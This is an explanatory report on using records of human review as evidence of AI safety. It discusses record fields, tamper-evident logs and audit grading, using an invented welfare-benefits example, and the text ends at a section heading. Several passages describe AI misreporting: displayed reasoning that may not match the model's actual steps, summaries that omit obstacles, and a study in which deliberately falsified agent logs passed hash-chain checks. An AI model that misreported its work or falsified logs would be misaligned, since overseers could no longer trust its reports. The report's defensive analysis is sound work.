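# Using records of human review as evidence of AI safety in procurement, regulation and insurance

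## What a record of human review is and who might rely on it

In human review, a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action and has the power to accept, change or reject it. Welfare offices, hospitals, banks and employers use human review as a safeguard on automated decisions, and many keep a record of the checks. People outside the organisation, such as a public body choosing a supplier, a regulator looking into a complaint or an insurer setting a premium, may also want to use that record to judge whether the AI system is safe in use. The record is evidence on this question, but less direct than it may seem.

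The definition of human review should include the power to change the outcome. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people and has no real influence on the result. "Human oversight" is a wider term. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any deliberate human activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. That includes a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report and a developer who notices over many cases that a model has drifted and retrains it. Human review is the part of oversight that deals with individual outputs.

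Organisations often mention human review to reassure people. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the habit of presenting a "human in the loop" as protection against system error without examining what that human does.

In an invented example, a public agency pays a contractor to decide claims for a welfare benefit. The contractor uses an AI system, bought from a software company, to draft 20,000 decisions a month. A team of eight specialists checks every draft before the contractor sends it, and each specialist has 120 hours a month for the task. The software company is the provider (the organisation that supplies the AI system), and the contractor is the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work).

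The specialists have 960 hours a month between them, which is an average of 2.88 minutes per draft. In that time, a specialist has to open the file, read the draft, compare it with the claimant's evidence, decide, and record the decision. Each specialist does this 2,500 times a month. The average does not prove that the checks are poor, because routine renewals may need only thirty seconds, leaving more time for hard cases. But "a specialist checks every decision" suggests a stronger safeguard to readers who don't know the average time per check.

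### Three forms of review

The specialists in the example approve each output before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight can matter most at this stage, because a person can still intervene before anyone is harmed. The paper also describes a stricter version, the "four-eyes principle", in which two people judge the same case, either one after the other or separately without seeing each other's answer. If the same eight specialists had to check every draft twice, they would have less than a minute and a half for each check.

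Many organisations instead check a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. The EDPS names welfare distribution among the high-volume settings where this may be the only practical option, but acknowledges that a harmful decision may do its damage before anyone reviews it, and that the check doesn't protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. Sampling does allow a closer look at each case. If the contractor sampled 10% of its decisions, the specialists would have nearly 29 minutes for each of 2,000 cases, and 18,000 letters would go out unread. A careful check of a random sample would also let the contractor estimate how often the AI system is wrong, while a hurried check of every decision may not give a reliable estimate.

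In the remaining form, escalation, the system selects the cases a person sees. In the EDPS's example, an automated eligibility system might refer a claim to a person when income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will refer such cases. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for it to defer.

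Where a mechanism for escalating outputs to human reviewers does exist, small technical choices can decide how many outputs reach them. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. All eight were about equally accurate against human coding, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same escalation rule to each, flagging any output whose confidence score, taken from the model's own probabilities, fell below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the default configuration, the rule helped somewhat. It flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, against 69.6% overall. In the configuration that flagged 0.9%, which had the model reason step by step before answering, the rule found almost none of the errors, and accuracy among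 the rest was 68.7%, against 68.5% overall.

Yorke points out that the procedure for extracting the score may be partly at fault, because it could read a probability from a point in the text before the final answer. The result concerns that procedure, and the study did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged cases. It is still a fair warning, because if the same spread held for 20,000 benefit drafts, the same written rule could send the specialists anywhere from 180 to 8,200 cases.

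### The record, the audit trail and assurance

A review record is a stored account of one human review. It includes who the reviewer was, what they checked and when, what information they had, and the outcome. One possible outcome is an override, in which the reviewer changes or rejects what the AI system proposed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, treats the human decision itself as evidence and would store it with the approver's identity and authority, the information they were shown, and any modifications.

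An audit trail is all the review records together with the related system logs, kept so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. The contractor's trail would grow by 20,000 review records a month. Logs alone are not an audit trail. Software produces them as a by-product, whereas an audit record, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* uses the term, comes with rules about who may see it, how long the organisation keeps it and how it is protected from alteration. An organisation cannot always fill gaps in the trail later. Phiri (2026) asked on a European Commission forum, in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, whether a hospital could show what a clinician had seen on the screen six months after the clinician overrode an AI recommendation. Phiri wrote that many organisations can show that an override occurred, but far fewer can show the circumstances. This is one practitioner's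 impression and is not based on a survey, but if nothing captured the screen at the time, nobody can recover it later.

Assurance is a justified conclusion that a stated claim about a system is true, reached by someone able to challenge the evidence. An audit trail is evidence, and a deployer who hands one over has not yet provided assurance. *Systems and software engineering*, the ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, describes assurance in terms of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The standard does not cover continuously managed services such as a benefits operation, so the contractor can use its method but cannot cite it as an authority. People tend to leave out the argument. They state a claim, such as "our decisions are safe", attach a large quantity of evidence, and leave the reader to assume that the evidence supports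 the claim.

It also matters who does the checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that developers, deployers and outside firms can all carry out assurance. It gives outside firms a particular role in independent verification and reports that they often struggle to get the information they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company chooses to provide, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception. The scheme is for developers of the most capable AI models, not companies that only deploy them, but the grading idea can easily be applied to deployers too. A summary of override figures that the contractor wrote itself belongs near the bottom of any such scale.

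### What the buyer, the regulator and the insurer each decide

The buyer in the example is the agency. It has to decide whether to sign with this contractor and then, each month, whether to continue, demand changes or leave. Providers can design a system that permits oversight, as the law firm DLA Piper observes in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), but the deployer controls who reviews, how much time they get, what training they have and how managers measure their productivity. So the agency needs evidence of how the contractor's reviewers work day to day, which a description of the software's override button can't provide.

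A regulator asks the narrower question of whether an organisation has met its legal duties. The EDPS does this for AI systems in the EU's own institutions (*Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, 2026). Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, in UK data protection law, human review helps to determine whether a decision was "solely automated" and is also a compliance task in itself. Even if a regulator found that the contractor had complied, many claimants could still have received wrong decisions.

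Wrong decisions matter to an insurer to the extent that they lead to claims. Underwriting, the decision whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price, requires some estimate of how often claims will arise and how much each will cost. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers find the risks of the most advanced AI hard to cover because they are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, and that some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether. They hope that audits will produce standardised figures for underwriters to use. The figures in review records are mostly counts of approvals and overrides, not losses. The insurer also has to consider that one fault repeated in thousands of letters could bring many claims at once.

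### From the record to safety

To get from a record of human review to the conclusion that a deployment is safe, one has to establish a chain of five claims:

1. The record is true and complete.
2. The review took place.
3. The reviewer was competent and free to disagree.
4. The reviewers caught the errors.
5. The remaining harm is acceptable.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If any claim fails, the record is no longer a reason to think the deployment is safe. That doesn't show the deployment is dangerous, since an AI system that rarely errs might be safe without review.

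Records have integrity if nobody has altered them since they were made. The contractor can store its records so that any later tampering would be visible. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that the records include. If 20,000 letters went out and the contractor holds 19,400 records, somebody should ask about the other 600. Even if the records are unaltered, complete and accurate, they may show only that a specialist pressed "approve", which a specialist can do without opening the file.

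Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can answer a yes-or-no question about an event only if it contains the facts on which the answer depends. For example, whether a person could have intervened depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so at the moment of decision. A log of actions, times and permissions contains neither fact, and more entries of the same kind would not help. Janssen supports the argument by working through cases and has designed a test with expert panels, which has no results yet. The test is hardly needed to show that a record without the necessary facts cannot answer the question. Janssen claims very little about what a record with all the right fields would prove, because it could still be selective or made in bad faith.

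Financial auditors faced the same problem long before AI. Company managers review the accounts and sign them off, and an outside auditor has to judge whether those reviews work. The PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, says in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. It says auditors should find out what steps the reviewer took, how discrepancies were followed up, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority for the job.

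A review can take place even if the reviewer lacks competence or authority. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. Formal authority does little to meet these conditions. Advisers in Polish job centres had the right to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some of their managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. Every field in a record from such an office could be accurate, including the one stating that the adviser had authority to override the algorithm, even if the adviser was not free to use it.

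Even a capable and independent specialist may miss errors, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The relevant measure is the detection rate, the share of the AI system's errors that reviewers catch. An error that passes review and takes effect is an escaped error. Suppose the specialists made 400 overrides last month, all of them correct. If the AI system made 500 errors, the detection rate was 80% and 100 errors escaped. If it made 2,000, the detection rate was 20% and 1,600 escaped. The review records could look the same in both cases because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. An absence of known errors does not show that review works either. The PCAOB cautions that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from having found no misstatements, and has to test the control directly.

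A detection rate counts missed errors without measuring the harm they cause, so a hundred small overpayments count the same as a hundred families wrongly refused money for rent. Reviewers can also add errors, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so some of the harm may come from overrides that should never have happened. A long list of good catches can even count against the deployment. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes as deficient in design, and says it should stay out of use until someone has dealt with the risks. The contractor also cannot log what level of harm is acceptable, because that depends on who is relying on the record. An insurer may be content to cover a hundred wrongful refusals a month if the premium is high enough, while the agency, which answers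 to the people refused, may find them unacceptable whatever the premium.

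## What to record about each review

A review record should be clear enough that someone reading it a year later can work out what happened without asking the reviewer, who may have left. *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* (Sharma, 2026) points out that a ticked box confirming human approval is weak evidence. The fuller record below is for one of the contractor's 20,000 monthly drafts, an invented claim in which the AI system proposed a refusal and the specialist changed it to an award.

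| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Which decision is this? | Claim 118204, second draft, from the routine queue |
| Model and configuration version | Which system wrote the draft? | Drafting software 4.2; model requested: Drafter-L; model used: Drafter-L, build of 14 September 2026; instructions version 31; benefit rules of 1 October 2026 |
| AI output | What did the system propose? | Refuse: monthly income of €2,140 is above the €1,900 limit (full letter attached) |
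| What the screen showed | What could the reviewer have known? | Draft letter and income summary; no confidence score. Specialist opened the bank statement but not the claimant's covering letter |
| Reviewer identity and qualification | Who decided, and were they competent and entitled to? | Specialist 07; passed the income-rules assessment in March 2026; may change or reject any draft, from 1 April 2026, still in force |
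| Opening and decision times | How long did the reviewer have the case open? | 12 November 2026, 10:42:08 to 10:47:31 |
| Decision | What did the reviewer do with the proposal? | Override: award instead of refusal, before any letter went out |
| Reason | Why? | Code: income miscounted. Note: "€400 on 3 October is a one-off tax refund. Regular income is €1,740." |
| Final outcome | What happened to the claimant? | Award letter went out on 13 November; no appeal or correction by 30 November |

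The software can fill in most of this by itself. The specialist supplies the decision and the reason, and somebody has to add the outcome later.

### The fields

The case identifier has to point to a particular draft, because the system may write the same letter more than once. If it produced a third draft after the specialist approved the second, the approval could be attached to a letter nobody had read. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents that work with spatial data, stores as part of the approval the exact revision of the plan that the person authorised.

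A model's name is not enough to identify the system that wrote the draft. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a record format for AI agents that write software, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that ran. The two can differ because a customer may request a model by its general name and get whichever dated version the supplier is running that week. Yorke's test of one escalation rule on eight set-ups of the same model showed that the configuration matters too. Sharma would also want to know which thresholds the customer had set and whether anyone had changed the system between testing and use.

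The contractor should store the AI output exactly as the system produced it. If specialists edit drafts in place and the software saves only the finished letter, there is no record of what they overrode.

The field for what the screen showed is the hardest to fill in afterwards. Royce Priem, replying to Phiri in the forum thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, argues that it is also hard to establish afterwards whether the reviewer could still intervene, which is why the sample record notes that no letter had gone out. The screen entry lists separately what was displayed, what the specialist opened and what they left unopened. If the covering letter later turned out to contain the decisive fact, an investigator would know that the specialist could have read it. The entry shows that the specialist opened the bank statement, but not that they read it.

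A review record needs to identify the reviewer, but some systems do not. In Kainan and Hershman's format, the accountable owner is a mandatory field and reviewers are optional, which may suit software teams that let some changes through without a human check. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a firm whose new logs identified the customer organisation using the AI system but not the individual overseeing it. The record also needs dates for the reviewer's authority because, as Janssen notes, delegated authority is valid only if, at the moment of the act, it had been granted, had not been revoked, and covered that act. Qualifications need dates too, since a link to the current training register would show what the reviewer is qualified to do today, not at the time of the review.

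The opening and decision times in the example are 5 minutes and 23 seconds apart. This is an upper limit on how long the specialist spent reviewing the claim, because they may have been on the telephone for part of that time.

The decision field needs more than two options. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, checks separately for the powers to disregard, override and reverse an output. For the contractor, it is at least as important to record whether the reviewer changed the result or only the wording. If correcting a misspelt street name counts as an override, a total of 400 overrides is little evidence about the AI system's decisions.

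The final outcome may take months to arrive and may reach a different organisation. If the agency hears the appeals, the contractor will learn the result only if the agency sends it back. Without that result, the record shows that the specialist and the AI system disagreed, but not which was right. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists this delay in outcomes as one of six kinds of decay that a decision record has to withstand.

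The contractor will probably have to assemble its own format. Solozobov looked at more than 25 existing formats for logging automated decisions and found none that combined the model's output, the rules that applied, the links to other systems, and governance information such as human overrides. Solozobov's own format combines all four, but Solozobov also chose the criteria and assessed the format from published benchmarks, without a trial in a working organisation.

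### Full or sampled records

A contractor that reviews only a sample of drafts still needs an entry for every draft, because otherwise nobody can tell what share of the work the sample covered. *ComplianceAtlas* counts logging that is manual or covers only a sample as a compliance gap. For systems that make very many decisions, Solozobov suggests a minimal entry for every event, more context for events that cross a threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. The contractor could treat every refusal as high-stakes.

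The record also has to show how each case reached a reviewer, which is why the sample entry mentions the routine queue. Suppose the contractor no longer checks every draft. Its specialists review 1,000 drafts that the system referred to them and 2,000 picked at random from the remaining 19,000. They override 300 of the referred drafts and 40 of the random ones. A reader who can't separate the two groups sees 340 overrides in 3,000 reviews, or 11.3%, and might expect about 1,930 faulty drafts among the 17,000 that nobody reviewed. The override rate in the random group is 2%, which gives an estimate of 340 faulty drafts. This estimate still leaves out the kinds of error that specialists don't notice.

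### Coded or written reasons

Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but written reasons can capture things nobody foresaw when drawing up the list of codes. Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the forum thread, says a rationale that records only the conclusion is just a label. Shiraki would have reviewers write down what the decision was about, what they were trying to protect, the limits of their authority, and how they reached their judgement.

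The contractor's specialists don't have time to write a reason for every draft. If a one-sentence reason takes 30 seconds, writing one for all 20,000 drafts would take about 167 of their 960 hours. Choosing a code in three seconds would take about 17 hours. It would be better to require a code for every draft, and a sentence for every override and for some approvals that the software picks at random. Requiring sentences only for overrides would make disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing, which might lead a tired specialist with a long queue to approve more drafts.

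The most useful written reasons give details an outsider can check, rather than opinions such as "income looks wrong". For example, an outsider can compare a note about a €400 tax refund on 3 October with the bank statement.

### The reviewer's own judgement, before or after

In most workflows the reviewer sees the AI system's proposal before recording a decision. If the decision matches the proposal, the record can't show whether the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone.

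*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared participants' independent estimates from pathology tissue images with the estimates they gave when they could see an AI system's suggestion. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the suggestion and 1 means adopting it, the average was 0.51. Without time pressure, participants' own estimates influenced the final answer more than the AI system's did (0.57 against 0.41). Under time pressure, the two were nearly equal (0.50 against 0.48). Moving towards the suggestion is not necessarily a mistake, since the suggestion may be better than the original estimate. Calculating any of these figures requires the participants' independent estimates.

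The contractor could do the same by hiding the draft until the specialist has entered a provisional decision. If that took 15 minutes a case, doing it for 400 randomly chosen claims a month would use 100 hours and reduce the average time for the other drafts from 2.88 minutes to 2.63. This seems worthwhile, because it would show how often specialists change their minds after seeing the draft. Doing it for all 20,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, which the contractor doesn't have.

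### The interaction-trace gap

The sample record describes a single review of a finished draft. Specialists may work more closely with the system, for example by asking it questions or sending a letter back for redrafting. If a specialist rejects two drafts in conversation with the system and approves the third, a log that starts with the third would show an approval and no override, and would omit two of the system's errors.

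*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes this a general criticism. Current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between the person and the system, for example when it is unclear which of them is responsible for what, or when a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. It calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record with six elements, which might look like this in the benefits example:

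- authority transitions: a specialist takes over a claim that the system had been handling;
- the system's declared role and its observed role: the contractor calls the software a drafting aid, but its letters go out unchanged;
- oversight checkpoints: the points at which a specialist should check the work, and whether they did;
- repair episodes: the specialist tells the system that it has misread a payslip, and it redrafts the letter;
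- grounding signals: the specialist and the system confirm that they are both using October's income;
- final decision ownership: the named person who answers for the letter.

The sample record already includes the checkpoint and the owner. Repair episodes are the most valuable addition, because they capture errors that the record would otherwise show as clean approvals. A single review record can't establish the observed role, because one unchanged letter isn't enough evidence. Someone would have to work it out from thousands of records.

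The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. These examples show what the extra fields would contain, but they don't show whether investigators would reach better conclusions with them. The paper also claims that ordinary logs fall short of the EU AI Act's logging rule. The rule's wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, refers to events relevant to risk and monitoring. Janssen considers the Act's separate provision on human oversight a stronger basis for demanding more than ordinary logs.

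### Actions rather than stated reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. An organisation might want to store this text as the explanation of each output. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, lists chain-of-thought logging as a form of enhanced documentation in a consultation report on AI in financial institutions.

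AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's reply to that consultation, asks the FSB to prefer records of what the system and the people around it did over records of the model's displayed reasoning. These "execution records" would include inputs and outputs, retrieved documents, tool use, permissions exercised, human approvals and overrides, and the consequences. AIUC's main reason is that displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps the model actually took, as an annex to the FSB's own report acknowledges. Someone who reads a plausible chain of thought may then be confident in a wrong explanation. AIUC adds that storing the reasoning can create privacy and security risks and expose legally privileged or proprietary information. It would allow summaries of the reasoning as a supplement if readers treat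 them as "unverified explanations".

AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument because it publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents whose controls include records of tool use. The argument is still sound, because an outsider can check a log of the documents a system opened against the case file, but has nothing comparable to check a chain of thought against.

A model's account of its own work may also leave out an obstacle, such as a missing file. Suppose the benefits system can't open a claimant's bank statement and drafts a refusal from its other information. If its summary omits this, the specialist has no reason to look for the problem. An execution record would contain the failed attempt to open the file, and the software could show that failure on the specialist's screen before the letter goes out.

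Kainan and Hershman would keep the chain of thought in a session log that is as complete as the software allows. It might give an investigator a useful lead, for instance if it contains a reference to a document that the system should not have had. For routine benefit letters, occasional leads probably do not justify the privacy and legal drawbacks that AIUC describes.

### What it costs to keep records

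Storing the records is the smallest cost. If each record includes a one-megabyte image of the screen, the contractor's 20,000 records a month take up 240 gigabytes a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

The effect on staff is more serious, because a log of opening and decision times also shows how fast each specialist works. If managers use it to set targets, specialists have a reason to hurry, or to leave easy cases open so that their times look respectable. The times then become worse evidence of how carefully anyone checked. *Engaged AI Governance* reports that the firm it studied would have had to change its login and logging systems to identify individual overseers, and that this might conflict with data privacy. The sample record uses a number, Specialist 07, instead of a name. The contractor can keep the list matching numbers to names separately and open it only for an investigation.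 This limits casual monitoring, although colleagues in a team of eight could often guess who Specialist 07 is.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose claimants' private records to developers or auditors who do not need them. It recommends limits on what the logs may be used for, role-based access, retention rules, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. It also finds that people whose accounts or transactions were changed often have no equivalent of the detailed logs available to developers. A claimant who appeals needs to know which income figure the contractor used and who checked it, but has little use for the instructions version. The contractor can store less personal data by recording a reference to the exact version of the bank statement instead of a copy, but the reference is useless if the agency deletes the case file before it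 is needed. Making records impossible to alter can also conflict with a person's legal right to have data erased, as Solozobov notes of records on a blockchain.

Records can also end up in court, because each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A file of overrides lists the AI system's mistakes in the contractor's own words, which would be useful to a claimant's lawyer. Producing records can also take a lot of work. In a recent copyright case, a New York judge ordered the AI music company Udio to give Sony Music a sample of its logs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The two companies had hired a neutral statistician to help them choose a representative sample, and had twice asked for more time for the sample alone.

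Discovery doesn't always produce the records that would settle a dispute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them, which Workday disputes. Sharma describes a May 2026 order in which the court refused the applicants some of Workday's bias tests, which were privileged because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused them Workday's customers' data, because they hadn't shown that Workday legally controlled it. The evidence in the benefits example is also split among organizations, because the software company knows which model ran, the contractor has the reviews, and the agency has the appeals. A contractor that tests its reviewers through its lawyers may be able to keep the results from claimants, but it could lose that protection by sharing them with the agency or an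 insurer.

### The case for keeping less

All of this is an argument for keeping very little data. Nobody can steal data that an organisation doesn't hold, use it to discipline staff or obtain it through a court. Some companies go as far as "zero data retention", where the AI supplier does not store prompts or outputs after processing them.

People outside the organisation may also draw conclusions from missing records. On 3 December 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess companies' compliance programmes. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around an AI system, and of what the system did. Under the memo, they should also examine whether a choice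 of zero data retention was reasonable and whether the company kept other evidence. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Robinson considers it an open question how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with privacy law.

The reply is stronger for public bodies, because the public can't hold them to account for decisions that those bodies can't reconstruct. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that US federal agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. The US National Archives (NARA) confirms in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026)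 that agencies may dispose of AI-related federal records only under a schedule it has approved.

The argument for keeping less is persuasive for chains of thought, copies of bank statements and recordings of whole sessions, but weak for the nine fields. Without those fields, a contractor could neither defend a correct decision nor explain a wrong one. A contractor could reasonably keep the fields for years and delete bulkier material sooner, subject to any legal minimum, as long as it sets the schedule in advance and suspends deletion once a dispute begins. The deadline for appeals should determine how long the bulkier material is kept. If claimants have a year to appeal and the contractor deletes screen images after six months, the images will be gone in many of the cases where someone needs them.

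## Showing that the record is complete and unaltered

The contractor writes and stores its own review records, and it benefits if they look good. An outsider who receives its file for November has to check whether anyone changed the records after the specialists made them and whether any are missing. Cryptography is good at detecting later changes. To find missing records, the outsider needs to compare the file with a list that the contractor didn't write.

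### How to expose later changes

The usual methods start from a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's fingerprint from the record's content and the fingerprint before it. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed logging design for AI agents, writes this as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the content of record i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. Here is a chain of three of the contractor's records, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

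| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 118203: refusal approved | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Claim 118204: refusal changed to award | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | Claim 118205: award approved | b409 | 2fd6 |

Suppose a manager later edits record 2 so that the specialist appears to have approved the refusal. The new text gives the fingerprint e85a instead of b409, so a program that recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at record 2. But the manager could also replace b409 with e85a and recalculate record 3, whose fingerprint might change from 2fd6 to 91c3. The chain would then be consistent again, and the edit could be detected only if somebody outside the contractor had kept a copy of the original last fingerprint.

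Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, guards against this by storing the chain's length and last fingerprint in a separate file. According to its documentation, the file is on the same computer as the chain, so anyone who controls the computer could change both. The contractor could address this with little effort by emailing the agency the number of records and the last fingerprint every evening, though changes made before the email is sent would still go undetected.

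A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one record without seeing the others, so a claimant could check their own record without learning about anyone else's case. With three records, the software hashes each one to get a fingerprint, joins the first two fingerprints and hashes the result, then joins that hash to the third fingerprint and hashes again. The final fingerprint is called the root. To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the contractor shows record 2 and the fingerprints of records 1 and 3, and anyone who holds the root can repeat the calculation and compare the result. For 20,000 records, a proof needs at most 15 fingerprints. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for public grants, with further proofs that each new version of the tree still contains the old one. A Merkle tree can't reveal a record that nobody put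 into it, and if the contractor holds the only copy of the root, the contractor can rebuild the whole tree after changing records.

A digital signature shows whose key signed a record. The signer produces the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The manager who edited record 2 would invalidate its signature and could not make a new one without the private key. But if the contractor's server holds all eight specialists' keys, a valid signature shows only that the server signed the record.

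To establish the date of its records, the contractor sends its latest fingerprint, but not the records, to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that the fingerprint existed at that time. According to *Mandato*, timestamps from a provider with qualified status under the EU's eIDAS regulation carry a legal presumption of integrity. A timestamp can't reveal changes made before it, so a contractor that obtains one a month has up to a month to alter a record before the next timestamp.

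The service also has to be independent of the parties to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects cloud logs with fingerprints, but anyone checking them has to trust Amazon, which runs the service. In the benefits example, the same problem would arise if the software company stored the logs and the dispute was about its software.

### A false entry made at the start

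None of these methods can detect an entry that was false from the start. Suppose no specialist opened claim 118203, and a script entered the approval to clear a backlog. The chain, the tree, the signature and the timestamp would all pass their checks, because nobody has changed the entry since.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a program that has AI models carry out coding tasks. They then made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

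A separate process, outside the program's control, also recorded the messages between the program and the model. Comparing the two accounts exposed all 28 false logs. In a later test with a different model and rules fixed in advance, the same kind of comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second account. Twenty people read altered and unaltered logs, with three people assigned to each log. By majority verdict, they identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Logs can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used program of this type, omitted some of the model's actions from its log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

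The experiments used short coding tasks, so the detection figures may not apply to benefit claims. The hash chain's failure should still apply, because it does not depend on the task. For benefit letters, a second record of what was sent is fairly easy to find, but a second record of whether a specialist read the draft is much harder to find.

### Grading the auditor and the evidence

An outsider may also rely on an auditor who has checked the records, and then needs to know how independent that auditor is. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper that first appeared in September, argue that independence is a matter of degree. They grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three axes:

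- Principal: who controls the auditor? A team that reviews its own work gets 0. An auditor whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3.
- Substrate: how much technology does an AI auditor share with the system it audits? The same model, tools and hosting get 0. An auditor with no shared AI components and its own route to the data gets 3.
- Evidence: who could have altered the records without anyone noticing?

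The evidence grades build on the methods described above:

| Grade | Typical evidence | Tampering that would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of its work | None |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | Changes by the AI system |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree, with the root witnessed by an outsider | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
| 3 | Records made on hardware that can prove which program ran | Also records the provider fabricated before sealing them |

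Even grade 3 fails if someone has compromised the hardware, and it shows which program ran, not that the program worked correctly.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the contractor's compliance team rechecks letters with a second AI system that is built on the same model and reads the contractor's ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets 0. Now suppose the agency appoints a human auditor, with access rights written into the contract, who rechecks the letters by hand from the original case files. The first two grades could then both be 3, but if the contractor still kept only ordinary logs, the third grade would be 1 and so would the overall grade.

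This weakest-link rule makes sense because anyone who wants an undeserved good report has to defeat only one of the three protections. An auditor under the contractor's control can sign anything, an AI auditor with the same blind spots will miss the same errors, and altered records can support any conclusion. Averaging the grades would give credit for protections that a cheat can bypass.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations only partly support using the lowest grade as the overall grade. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2% and the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6%, but understated it more often. In their model, an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 also does better in the worst case than one with 2, 2 and 2, although its overall grade is lower. A buyer should therefore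 ask for all three grades.

In the paper's model, an internal audit like the compliance team's would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see. This figure follows from the model's stated parameters and is not a field measurement. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second AI system's misses have the same cause as the first system's, which gives it a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values for these two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human team might find by itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates for a real system.

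### Integrity is not coverage

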